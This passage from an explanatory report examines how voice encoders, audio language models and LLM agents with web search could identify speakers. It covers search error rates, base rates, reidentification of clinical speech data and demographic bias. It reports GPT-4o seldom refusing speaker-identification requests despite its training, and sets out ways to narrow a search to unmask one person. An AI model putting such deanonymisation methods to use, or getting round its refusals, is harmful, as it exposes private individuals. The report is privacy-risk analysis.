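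They also tried a more realistic case, using interviews published by Anthropic in which scientists described their use of AI. Some details had been removed to protect the scientists' identities. The agent tried to identify 33 of them and named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they had to check by hand and could not be certain. If they were right, the agent identified 27% of the scientists despite the missing details, compared with 67% on Hacker News.

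None of these experiments used audio, so applying their results to recordings requires inference. A podcast guest may talk for an hour about her job, her family and where she lives. Once software has transcribed the conversation, a language model can use the transcript as it would forum posts.

Voice matching would make such a search more powerful because it combines clues from different recordings. The podcast gives Ruth's first name and mentions the depot, and the old video may reveal her employer. A good agent might then find her by looking for a woman called Ruth who works for that company and lives in a town that argued about a depot, even if she had never spoken at the council meeting.

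Voice can also confirm a guess. If the agent suggests three possible women, the searcher can look for a recording of each and compare it with the podcast. This is speaker verification, which is much easier than finding one voice among millions. The comparison also lets the searcher catch the agent's mistakes, a check that someone investigating a written account doesn't have.

At $1 to $4 per voice, people would probably use this method on chosen targets first. A few dollars is unlikely to deter someone who wants to name one podcast guest. Investigating all 123 million voices in the podcast index imagined earlier would cost between $123 million and $492 million, at least 200 times the estimated cost of computing the index. Grouping the voices by speaker first would reduce that cost considerably.

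A transcript also preserves some of a speaker's habits, such as favourite words and ways of starting a sentence. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi et al., 2026) tested whether language models could use these habits to tell if two podcast transcripts came from the same person. The models compared a passage of about 200 words with a set of remarks from another episode. The two best models, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, had equal error rates between 25% and 29%, where guessing would give 50%. When the threshold was set to accept only 1% of different-speaker pairs, GPT-5-mini still recognised 27.7% of same-speaker pairs.

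This makes words far weaker evidence than the voice itself. The experiment also compared pairs of episodes rather than searching an archive, and the researchers could not separate a person's style from personal facts that came up in both episodes. That distinction hardly matters to someone trying to identify a speaker, because repeated mentions of a twin brother are as useful as a habit of saying "to be fair".

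### Models that recognise a voice directly

An *audio language model* takes in sound directly, so it can use the voice as well as the words. If its training data included enough of someone's speech, it might name that person without searching a gallery. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The test began with 150 clips of each of 12 public figures, from videos released after the model's training data ended. Clips were discarded if GPT-4o could name the speaker from the transcript alone. The table shows how often the model named the speaker correctly in the remaining clips, excluding those where it refused to answer.

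| Speaker | Known as | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | politician | 100.0% |
| Kamala Harris | politician | 72.1% |
| Grant Sanderson | YouTuber | 70.1% |
| Barack Obama | politician | 64.4% |
| Vandana Shiva | activist | 52.7% |
| Samuel Jackson | actor | 49.2% |
| Andrew Ng | AI researcher | 43.7% |
| Billie Eilish | singer | 42.6% |
| Nikki Glaser | comedian | 40.7% |
| Fei-Fei Li | AI researcher | 35.7% |
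| Jimmy Donaldson | YouTuber | 31.8% |
| Ocean Vuong | poet | 11.5% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, but in this experiment it refused only 1.5% to 16.1% of them, depending on the speaker.

Fame doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, came out ahead of Obama. This may be because his videos are mostly his own voice, which would give a model many clean examples, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

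Removing the clips whose speakers could be identified from the transcript makes it likely that the model was using sound. The words may still have helped, since a remark about physics might not identify anyone alone but could decide between two similar voices. A larger gap is that the test included no ordinary people. He and colleagues say that the ability may affect private individuals too, which is possible, but two minutes of Ruth at a council meeting would be very little for a model to learn from. She might face a different risk, that a model would mistake her for a celebrity who sounds like her. The experiment can't show how often that would happen.

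GPT-4o has been superseded, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026) gave models a sound clip and a question that they could answer only by identifying who or what they heard and then searching the web. In a side test of identification alone, Gemini-3-Pro was right for 75% of speech clips, and the best open model, Mimo-V2.5, for 29%. Judging by the percentages, this test appears to have used only 24 speech clips. It also didn't exclude clips whose words gave away the identity, so the 75% isn't comparable with the figures for GPT-4o.

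For people who are not famous, though, spoken words combined with web search may be the greater threat. A model with search tools does not need to recognize Ruth's voice. It can search for a page that mentions an unusual phrase or place name from the recording. *Omni-DeepSearch* found some sign of models moving back and forth between audio and search in this way. Gemini-3-Pro did better on the full questions than at identifying sounds in the side test, apparently because the question and the search results helped it revise its first guess.

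Refusals give uneven protection. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding in Southeast Asian languages, reports that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of its speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly. The same model refused at most 16.1% of the requests about any of the 12 public figures. If refusals vary this much between tests, people can't rely on them to stay anonymous. Instead of relying on refusals, He and colleagues would limit what the language model hears, giving it only a transcript when the task needs nothing more.

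General audio models are still much less accurate than dedicated encoders at comparing two unknown voices. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open audio model, to tell speakers apart, which lowered its equal error rate to 4.37% on a standard VoxCeleb test. The dedicated encoder ReDimNet2+ had an error rate below 4.37% even on degraded audio.

Audio language models are also unreliable on recordings with several speakers. *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested whether they could tell what one particular speaker was talking about. The models described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials, slightly worse than guessing. A searcher would therefore do better to match the voices with an encoder and use a language model to search the transcripts for the name.

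### Guessing personal traits from a voice

A voice can also suggest a speaker's age, sex or origins, which might narrow the search for a name. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 audio language models could infer eight traits from the sound of 22,064 clips. Most clips came from public lectures, and the speakers' backgrounds were documented. This table gives the average accuracy of the nine models that the benchmark classes as open source, and the best result from any of the 13.

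| Trait | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Health status | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Age | 30.5% | 50.3% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 47.2% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 54.1% |
| Income | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education | 14.5% | 58.3% |

Only the gender results are reliable. The high scores for income and education both come from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which identified social stratum correctly just 8% of the time. A model that could infer income and education from a voice should have done better on that closely related question, so its high scores may partly reflect default answers that happened to be correct.

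When the researchers gave the models only transcripts, accuracy fell below random guessing. They conclude that the models were relying on sound. That is probably true for gender and accent, but accuracy may also have fallen below chance because the models often gave no usable answer.

Most of the nine models almost never refused to guess someone's gender or accent. GPT-4o's audio version refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health.

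Combining models can improve the guesses. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who collected the television clips, built a system called Gifts that pairs an audio model with a text-only language model. The language model prompts the audio model for a guess, then sends it short follow-up questions about the audio. It uses the answers to check whether the guess is well supported and corrects it if necessary. Across 12 traits, including occupation, marital status and personality, Gifts beat audio models alone by 9.8% to 40.7%.

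In the television half of the test, the speakers are actors and the correct answers describe their characters. An actor playing a rich lawyer will try to sound like one, so a model can score well by matching television's portrayal of rich lawyers, even though not all real ones sound that way. The other half of the data came from real recordings, which are a better guide to how the system would perform on a stranger.

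Traits like these do little to help a searcher find a name. Suppose a searcher knows that Ruth lives in a town with 60,000 adults. Learning from her voice that she is a woman leaves about 30,000 people, and a correct ten-year age range might leave 5,000. If she mentions that she works at a hospital with 600 staff, that narrows the search more than both guesses together. A searcher who filters by the wrong age also excludes the right person, and with average accuracy on age at 30.5%, that would happen most of the time.

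The guesses could matter more after a search has found the name. A company that has linked Ruth's recordings could run the same models on them and add her supposed income and health to her file. Most of the file might be wrong even if her name was correct, and she would have no easy way to find out.

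## How often is a match right when the archive is large?

A search compares an unknown voice with every voice in the gallery, and each comparison is another chance to be wrong. An error rate that would be negligible for one pair of recordings can therefore make a search of thousands unreliable.

Suppose that software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A searcher takes the voice from Ruth's podcast and compares it with 6,000 named speakers, and Ruth is not among them. If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding one N times in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one false match is

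1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.0001 and N at 6,000, the searcher has about a 45% chance of attaching a stranger's name to Ruth's podcast. With 600 speakers the chance would be about 6%, and with 60,000 it would be almost 100%.

Raising the threshold lowers p. To keep the chance of a false match to 1% with 6,000 speakers, p has to be about 1 in 600,000. But a threshold that strict also rejects many genuine matches, because nobody sounds identical from one recording to the next. The equal error rate is therefore a poor guide to search. Even when it is as low as 0.17%, a search of 6,000 voices at the corresponding threshold would give about ten false matches.

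The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but neither is true of real voices. Suppose that the software never confuses nine people in ten with anyone else, while the tenth has a common-sounding voice and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but about 10% of searches produce a false match, instead of 45%, and those searches produce six each on average. The average therefore understates the risk for someone with a common-sounding voice, and some groups of speakers may face higher rates than others.

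Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested speaker identification on a gallery of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Every test voice belonged to someone in the gallery, so the software only had to pick the right actor. The best combination of encoders picked the wrong one 2.6% of the time, several times more often than with comparison groups of other Japanese speakers. When the test and gallery recordings came from different sessions, the lowest error rate was 13.0%. Kato attributes the difficulty to trained voices that resemble one another and to the range of styles each actor performs. Several corrections for hubness, the tendency of a few voices to come up as the closest match for many others, lowered the error rate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

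### Results from search tests

Researchers usually report two figures for a search. The *detection and identification rate* is the share of people in the gallery whom the software detects and matches to the right identity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of people outside the gallery whom it wrongly matches to someone in it.

Lin and colleagues, who released the VoxBlink2 collection of YouTube speech, measured both with galleries of three sizes. This table gives the detection and identification rate at two thresholds, which let through 1% and 0.1% of outsiders.

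| People in gallery | Samples of each person | Identified at 1% false alarms | Identified at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| 60 | 5 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 600 | 1 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| 600 | 5 | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| 6,000 | 5 | 87.1% | 24.9% |

Lin and colleagues ran these searches with an encoder that has a one-to-one equal error rate of 1.02% on a standard VoxCeleb test. The best encoder in the same paper is larger and has a rate of 0.17% on that test, so it would probably have produced better results than those in the table.

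The fall to 20.7% is suspiciously steep. Elsewhere in the table, using five samples of each person helps a great deal, but here it raises the figure only to 24.9%. Mistakes in the test set could explain this. Its speakers come from a cleaned version of VoxBlink, an earlier collection that treats each YouTube account as a person. If someone has two accounts, one might end up in the gallery while the other counts as an outsider. The software would then recognise the voice correctly, but the test would record a false alarm. To keep false alarms down to 0.1%, the threshold has to be set high enough to exclude these cases, which also excludes ordinary genuine matches. Extra samples would not help, because they also raise the scores of the duplicated people.

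Three duplicated people would use up the whole 0.1% in the largest test, which has 3,000 outsiders, if each outsider contributed the same number of clips. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 50 speakers by hand and put label accuracy at 72% for VoxBlink as a whole and 92% for VoxBlink2. The cleaned version of VoxBlink is presumably above 72%.

Lin and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data rather than the labels, because a face recognition system they tested on the same people also did much worse with the largest gallery. But a person with two accounts has the same face in both, so the labels could explain the face result equally well. The 66.4% figure seems more reliable than the 20.7%, because at that threshold extra samples help about as much as expected.

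The VoxWatch benchmark by Peri and colleagues offers a partial check, because its weakest encoder has the same equal error rate of 1.02% on the same VoxCeleb test. They set the threshold so that the software missed 5% of people on a watchlist, their term for a gallery. As the watchlist grew from 50 people to 500, the false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 16.1%. If comparisons were independent, it should have risen to about 22%. The smaller rise suggests that false matches do concentrate on certain voices, although the threshold may also have shifted slightly between the two lists.

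When Peri and colleagues instead held false alarms at 0.5%, the encoder missed 21.1% of the people on a list of 500. In Lin and colleagues' gallery of 600, with one sample per person, the software failed to identify 17% of people at 1% false alarms and 31% at 0.1%. The two tests roughly agree at this size. The longest list in VoxWatch has 1,210 people, so it can't be used to check the doubtful result for 6,000.

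A better encoder helps more in a search than one might expect from its one-to-one score. A stronger encoder in VoxWatch has an equal error rate of 0.41%, a little under half that of the weakest. When the list had 1,210 people and the encoder missed 5% of members, it gave false alarms for only 3.7% of outsiders, and calibration reduced this to 2.9%. Averaging the scores of two strong encoders cut false alarms by 44% compared with the better one alone.

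Both benchmarks predate the current encoders. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested ReDimNet2 on a task much like searching a council archive. The software divided long recordings by speaker and then had to name each segment or reject it as a stranger's. At a 1% false alarm rate, it correctly named 87.9% of segments in artificial conversations made from audiobooks, with 150 people in the gallery. In real Korean meetings, with only 53 people in the gallery, it named 81.6%. The older encoder in the table did better than that with 60 people, but the difference probably reflects the difficulty of meetings more than the quality of the encoders. Many turns in a meeting are short, and any mistake in dividing the recording carries over into the naming.

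Heo and colleagues improved these results by using the rest of the gallery as evidence. Ruth's voice sample resembles some people in the gallery more than others, and a new clip of Ruth should show the same pattern. A stranger who scores highly against Ruth will usually show a different pattern, so the software lowers a clip's score when the patterns differ. It also lowers the score when the clip's similarity to the other people in the gallery varies widely. These steps raised the share of correctly named segments to 91.1% in the artificial conversations and 85.3% in the real meetings. Adding a conventional form of score normalisation raised the share in the real meetings to 87.7%.

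Heo and colleagues also found a problem likely to affect a council archive. Recordings from the same or similar sessions produce more similar embeddings, whoever is speaking, because the room and the microphone affect the sound. People enrolled from one council meeting would share that sound. When they used the gallery itself as the comparison group for score normalisation, the shared sound counted as similarity between voices. With three common methods, the share of segments correctly named in the real meetings fell from 81.6% to between 42% and 48%. Normalising against unrelated voices from outside the gallery caused no such collapse.

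Accuracy depends on who is in the gallery as well as how many people it contains. Heo and colleagues drew four random groups of 75 people from the audiobook speakers. Before their improvements, the detection and identification rate ranged from 76.2% to 91.5% across the groups. A published rate for one gallery is therefore only a rough guide to another of the same size.

Researchers have studied galleries larger than 6,000 more for faces than for voices. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes research with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 faces, in which accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The scores of genuine matches hardly changed, but a larger gallery was more likely to contain a strong lookalike. Voice recognition may fare somewhat worse as galleries grow. With no threshold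 and one sample per person, Lin and colleagues' software ranked the right person first 98.1% of the time among 60 people, 94.4% among 600 and 88.1% among 6,000, so accuracy fell more with the second tenfold increase than with the first.

The podcast index imagined earlier, with 123 million voices, is far larger than any archive in these tests. To keep the chance of a false match in a search at 1%, an encoder would have to wrongly match no more than about one pair of voices in 12 billion.

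### Phone calls, old tapes and other languages

VoxCeleb consists of celebrity interviews on YouTube, and encoders that do well on it can do much worse on other audio. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated speaker recognition since 1996, provides a harder test. Its most recent evaluation (NIST, 2024) used phone calls and audio from video, and included pairs of recordings that differed in type or language. The speakers spoke Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. The evaluation tests one-to-one comparison, so its scores are a starting point for judging a search but don't measure search accuracy directly.

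Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, compared several encoders on both kinds of recording. A publicly available encoder trained on VoxBlink2 had an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb, but 8.06% on the NIST recordings, even after extra training on phone speech. The team's own encoder, built for phone calls, did worse on VoxCeleb, at 2.42%, but better on the NIST recordings, at 7.59%. Further training on 40-second stretches of speech lowered its NIST rate to 6.47%.

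Combining several encoders did better still. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues (2025), in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, report an equal error rate of 3.60% for the combination they entered and 3.37% for a recalibrated version tested afterwards. The recalibrated version's rate was 2.98% when both recordings were of the same type and 3.77% when one was a phone call and the other came from a video. A change of language made less difference, raising the rate from 3.16% to 3.59%. Ruth's recordings are all in one language but were made with different equipment, so only the first of these problems would affect them.

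Adding faces reduced errors much more than any of these adjustments. In the video part of the evaluation, Villalba and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 4.18% with voices alone, 2.07% with faces alone and 0.83% with both. A person who speaks on camera is therefore considerably easier to match than one recorded only in audio.

Longer clips give better results, but only up to a point. Most of the VoxWatch tests compared five seconds of speech with a 30-second sample. Peri and colleagues found that lengthening either recording helped, with little further gain beyond about 30 seconds. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that some systems even did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second ones. Ruth's two minutes at the council meeting are more than enough for a good sample.

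She might be a little harder to identify if the recording is old. In *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing*, Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed (2025) applied a standard encoder to UNESCO radio recordings made between 1952 and 1980. They compared recordings of the same person from different years. The cosine similarity fell as the gap widened, then levelled off at about ten years, although few pairs were more than 15 years apart. The median similarity was 0.76 when a person spoke the same language in both recordings and 0.60, with more variation, when the languages differed.

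These similarity scores don't measure how many searches would fail, which also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, for example, a typical same-language pair would pass and a typical pair in different languages would not. Ageing of the voice may not fully explain the decline, because broadcasters also changed their equipment over those decades. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed also suspect that some of the lowest same-language scores came from recordings of the wrong person. The ReDimNet2 test described earlier, which counted rejected recordings, is better evidence that ageing causes missed matches.

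Speaking style can matter even more. Kato cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues with ten female voice actors, in which the equal error rate was 2.60% when both recordings used the same character style and 25.10% when the styles differed. A milder version of this effect may occur when someone is angry at a council meeting and relaxed on a podcast.

Changes in age, language, equipment and style make recordings of one person less alike, so they mainly cause missed matches. Shared recording conditions make different people's recordings more alike and can cause false matches. An archive of meetings recorded on one microphone over 20 years would have both problems.

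### Why most matches can be wrong

Someone looking at a match needs to know how likely it is to be right, and the false alarm rate alone cannot answer that. The answer also depends on the *base rate*, the share of searched voices that really belong to someone in the gallery. If b is the base rate, D the detection and identification rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of matches that are right = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

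In Lin and colleagues' gallery of 6,000 people with one sample each, D is 66.4% and F is 1%. If a company searches for 100,000 voices and 1 in 1,000 belongs to someone in the gallery, the software correctly identifies about 66 of the 100 people who are in it and wrongly matches 999 of the 99,900 who are not. About 6% of the resulting 1,065 matches are right.

If 1 voice in 10 belongs to someone in the gallery, the software correctly identifies about 6,640 people and wrongly matches 900, so about 88% of the matches are right. The encoder, gallery and threshold are the same as before.

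The next table repeats the calculation for the stricter threshold, at which D is 20.7% and F is 0.1%.

| Searched voices that are in the gallery | Matches that are right, at 1% false alarms | Matches that are right, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 96% |

The stricter threshold makes each match more trustworthy, but the software then identifies only a fifth of the people it should, instead of two-thirds. If label errors did lower the 20.7%, the figures in the right-hand column are too low. Both columns leave out people in the gallery whom the software matches to the wrong name, and counting them would lower the figures slightly. The figures are also averages, and a score far above the threshold is better evidence than one that only just passes.

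The base rate will probably be low when a company compares podcast guests from all over the country with the people who have spoken at one town's council meetings, since hardly any of the guests will have spoken there. It will be much higher when a reporter compares the unnamed speakers at one meeting with people who spoke at earlier ones, because the same residents tend to come back. The reporter could reasonably treat a match as a strong lead, but the company should assume that almost all of its matches are wrong, even though each one may look just as convincing as the reporter's.

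### Could someone name the patients in a medical dataset?

Medical researchers who want to share speech recordings have to judge whether a recipient could identify the patients. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attacker who has recordings of named speakers, perhaps from YouTube, and tries to name as many people as possible in a dataset that contains only speech recordings.

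The large searches used celebrities from VoxCeleb in place of patients. The attacker compared recordings of 1,000 to 7,205 named people with recordings of 150 to 1,000 unnamed people. Only five people were in both sets, because most patients would have no named recording that an attacker could easily find. Every named person is compared with every unnamed one, so 6,000 named people and 1,000 unnamed people require 6 million comparisons.

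The software made about one false match for every 2.5 million comparisons. An earlier version of the work, *Risk of re-identification for shared clinical speech recordings* (2022), reports precision, the share of matches that are right. Precision was above 0.85 in searches of fewer than a million comparisons and below 0.5 in searches of more than three million. The paper concludes that the risk in practice appears small.

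Their finding that risk falls as the search grows is about how far the attacker can trust a match. The attacker correctly named about two of the five people in both small and large searches, but the large searches also produced an average of nearly three wrong names. That uncertainty gives the two correctly identified people some protection, but it is bad for the people wrongly named, who might now have someone else's medical condition attached to their names.

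The low precision also depends on how few of the unnamed people were in the named set. When the researchers put every unnamed person in the named set too, they found fewer than one wrong match for every hundred right ones, even with 6 million comparisons.

Wiepert and colleagues had good reason to think that the celebrity test overstated the danger. Their encoder, ECAPA-TDNN, had already been trained on most of the recordings, so it should have separated those voices better than strangers' voices. Newer encoders raise the risk, however, and the researchers acknowledge that improvements in the technology could raise it substantially.

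Smaller tests used real clinical recordings from the Mayo Clinic, with 500 named people, 55 unnamed people and five people in both sets. When everyone was repeating sentences, 66.5% of the matches were right. When the named people spoke sentences but the unnamed people held a long "aaah", a common exercise in speech examinations, almost every match was wrong. When both sets contained the "aaah", the software found all five people, with about four false matches for every ten correct ones. A hospital that shares only these sounds is therefore relying on there being no public collection of named people making them.

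### A searcher who narrows the field

The reassuring conclusion applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the speakers and wants to name as many as possible. Someone who wants to name one podcast guest is in a much better position, because they can use what the guest says about herself to choose a small gallery before comparing any voices.

In Ruth's case, the mention of a depot might lead to her town. Suppose 600 people have spoken at that town's council meetings. A guest who talks about the depot is far more likely to be one of them than a random podcast guest is, so the base rate might be 1 in 2. With Lin and colleagues' results for 600 people and one sample each, the software would identify 83% of the guests who are among the 600 at a 1% false alarm rate, and about 99% of its matches would be right. Even with a base rate of 1 in 10, about 90% would be right. Council and podcast recordings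 differ more than two YouTube clips might, so the real figures would probably be lower, but still far above the 6% of the bulk search.

A smaller gallery gives fewer chances of a false match, and choosing its voices well raises the base rate. Wiepert and colleagues warn that a patient who tells people about taking part in a study could reduce the named set to one person, and that an attacker could concentrate on online groups for people with a particular speech disorder.

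Some ways of narrowing the search reduce false matches more than others. Wiepert and colleagues calculate that comparing only men with men would remove 75% of the comparisons if each set were half male. An attacker who also compared women with women would remove only half. False matches would probably fall by a smaller percentage than comparisons, because software seldom confuses a man's voice with a woman's. Choosing people by topic removes similar and dissimilar voices alike. Choosing them by town falls somewhere between choosing by sex and choosing by topic, since the people who remain may share an accent and be harder than average to tell apart. A language filter can remove most of a large archive, but it will miss a bilingual speaker whose named recording is in the other language.

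A searcher with only a few candidates can also listen to them, which Wiepert and colleagues did not simulate, but listening is less dependable than it seems. Kato describes a preliminary experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of an online performer. When a pair of clips included the performer they followed, 56% accepted a different person's voice as the same speaker, although Kato's encoders easily told the two apart. Acted voices are probably harder to tell apart than voices in ordinary conversation, and each listener judged only one pair of each kind. Even so, a searcher who already expects to hear Ruth may well mistake another voice for hers.

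Checking the facts is better, provided the searcher uses new ones. If the podcast guest and the woman at the council meeting both mention two sons, that supports the match, but their both talking about the depot does not, because the searcher already used the depot to choose the gallery. If Ruth had never gone to the meeting and the software had picked out another woman who did, that woman would also live in the right town and have opinions about the depot, and the searcher could easily take this as confirmation.

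## Are some groups misidentified more often than others?

Speaker recognition software makes more false matches for some groups than for others, although researchers disagree about which groups are most affected. They usually test the software on pairs of recordings. The false match rate is the share of pairs from different people that the software accepts as the same person, and the miss rate is the share of pairs from the same person that it rejects.

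### One threshold, two groups

Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, which treats groups equally only if their scores have the same distribution. Suppose the software scores every pair of voices in group B 0.10 higher than a similar pair in group A, whether or not the two voices belong to the same person. Suppose also that the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the threshold is 0.40.

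| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, two different people | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average score, same person twice | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| False match rate at 0.40 | 0.13% | 2.28% |
| Miss rate at 0.40 | 2.28% | 0.13% |

The threshold is three standard deviations above the average score for strangers in group A, but only two above the average for strangers in group B. Group B therefore gets about 17 times as many false matches, and group A gets about 17 times as many misses.

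Yet the software is equally good at telling people apart in both groups. With a threshold of 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, each group would have an equal error rate of 0.62%. A researcher who compared only the equal error rates would find no difference between the groups.

Training data can cause a shift like this. If few speakers in the data have a particular accent, the accent helps a lot to distinguish them from the others, and the encoder may learn to treat it as part of a person's identity. Two strangers who share the accent would then score too high. Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-Gate*, give a similar explanation for differences between the sexes. They add that sex affects pitch and resonance, which also help to distinguish individuals, so an encoder can't discard them without losing information about who is speaking.

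### An audit by gender and nationality

Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, examined two models that the organisers of a popular speaker recognition competition had released as baselines. The larger model, with 8 million parameters, was designed for accuracy, and the smaller, with 1.4 million, for speed. Both were trained on VoxCeleb2, in which 61% of the speakers are male and 29% are from the United States, the largest national group.

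Hutiri and Ding used three test sets drawn from VoxCeleb1. The smallest has only 40 speakers, all with names beginning with E, and they consider it too small for a reliable evaluation. Another pairs clips at random from all 1,251 speakers. The hardest has 1,190 speakers and compares people only with others of the same gender and nationality, so the software can't succeed just by telling men from women. The next table gives error rates for the larger national groups relative to those of US men, at the threshold that worked best for all speakers together.

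| Group | Speakers | False match rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| US women | 368 | 2.05 | 0.93 |
| UK men | 127 | 3.53 | 0.70 |
| UK women | 88 | 7.85 | 0.62 |
| Canadian men | 29 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Canadian women | 25 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Australian men | 25 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Australian women | 12 | 5.60 | 0.60 |
| Indian men | 15 | 6.69 | 0.50 |
| Indian women | 11 | 13.04 | 1.25 |

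These figures seem to be multiples of the rates for US men, although Hutiri and Ding describe them as multiples of the average. Almost every large group has a false match figure above 1, which makes little sense if 1 is the average. By Hutiri and Ding's description, Indian women had 13 times the average false match rate and about 1.3 times the average miss rate, while US men were exactly average. If the figures are instead relative to US men, the average false match figure across all 18 groups, weighted by number of speakers, is about 2.5, and Indian women had roughly five times the average false match rate, which is still a large disparity.

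Like group B in the example, UK women and Indian men had many false matches and few misses, so a higher threshold would suit them better. Indian women had more of both errors than US men, and Hutiri and Ding found that the software was worse at telling Indian women's voices apart at any threshold. The smaller model was relatively worse than the larger one for some groups and better for others.

The 11 Indian women form at most 55 different pairs of people, so a few pairs with similar voices could account for much of their false match rate. The nationality labels come from citizenship as listed on Wikipedia, which is a poor guide to accent, especially for a country with as many languages as India. *As Biased as You Measure* (Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 8% and 17% of the same-speaker pairs, depending on nationality, compare two clips from one recording. Those pairs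 are easy to match, so the miss rates are too low, by different amounts for different groups.

When Hutiri and colleagues tested the larger model again on a revised set of pairs, the ranking of groups changed. At a threshold where the false match rate averaged 0.1%, it was 0.5% for Indian men and 0.3% for Indian women. The results also depend on the measure used. Indian men did better than average on equal error rate, but 57% worse than average on a measure that gives false matches more weight. Two earlier teams trained and tested on the same data but reached opposite conclusions about whether women did worse than men. The evidence that groups differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking.

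### Accents checked by ear

In *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022), Estevez and Ferrer listened to speakers' accents instead of relying on nationality alone. They chose VoxCeleb speakers from nine countries. For Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India, where English is not the main language or accents differ most from the US norm, they kept only people with a noticeable non-native accent. Some groups then had too few women, so the test used only men, 159 in total, with 17 to 19 for each accent.

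At one shared threshold, the software falsely matched 8.63% of pairs of different men with Indian accents, about ten times the rate for men with US accents. This happened because it scored those pairs too high, the kind of shift shown in the example. French, Italian and Spanish accents also caused problems, but German and Canadian accents did not, although the training data contained few speakers from either country. Estevez and Ferrer suggest that German and Canadian accents share more sounds with US and UK English.

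The software's underlying ability to separate voices varied much less between accents, and the differences could have come from which men were in each group. The encoders had also been trained on recordings of the test speakers, which probably made all the results better than they would be for new speakers. In a later study that included women, *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems Across Accent and Gender* (2023), Estevez and Ferrer found markedly worse results for women and for people with non-native accents.

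Some unequal errors arise before an encoder processes the voice, so a system can make them even if its encoder treats every group alike. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. They also note that diarization relies on assumptions about how adults usually take turns, so it may merge children with other speakers or drop them. If someone pauses for a long time mid-sentence, the system may cut off the rest of the remark.

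### Do newer encoders narrow the gaps?

Newer encoders make fewer errors for most groups, but they don't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) compared ECAPA-TDNN with the newer ReDimNet on two speech collections: EARS, which contains high-quality recordings (of 102 people in this test), and Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own devices. The table gives the encoders' equal error rates.

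| Group | ECAPA-TDNN | ReDimNet |
|---|---|---|
| EARS, women | 3.72% | 1.50% |
| EARS, men | 4.41% | 1.79% |
| Common Voice, teenage girls | 14.08% | 13.82% |
| Common Voice, teenage boys | 5.02% | 4.53% |
| Common Voice, women in their twenties | 5.41% | 3.67% |
| Common Voice, men in their twenties | 8.16% | 6.62% |
| Common Voice, women in their sixties | 11.11% | 5.60% |
| Common Voice, men in their sixties | 4.15% | 1.66% |

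On EARS, ReDimNet cut errors by about 60% for both sexes, and men's error rate stayed about 19% higher than women's. Among people in their sixties, women had the higher error rate. The difference between women and men shrank from 7.0 percentage points to 3.9, but the ratio grew from 2.7 to 3.4. Hutiri and colleagues recommend using ratios when error rates are small, because a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can look minor even when one group's error rate is several times another's.

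Oddly, a much better encoder barely improved the result for teenage girls. Wrong labels might be the cause, as in the largest VoxBlink search. Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*, warn that some people in the collection have several identity numbers and that some numbers cover several people. For example, classmates who shared an account would count as one girl.

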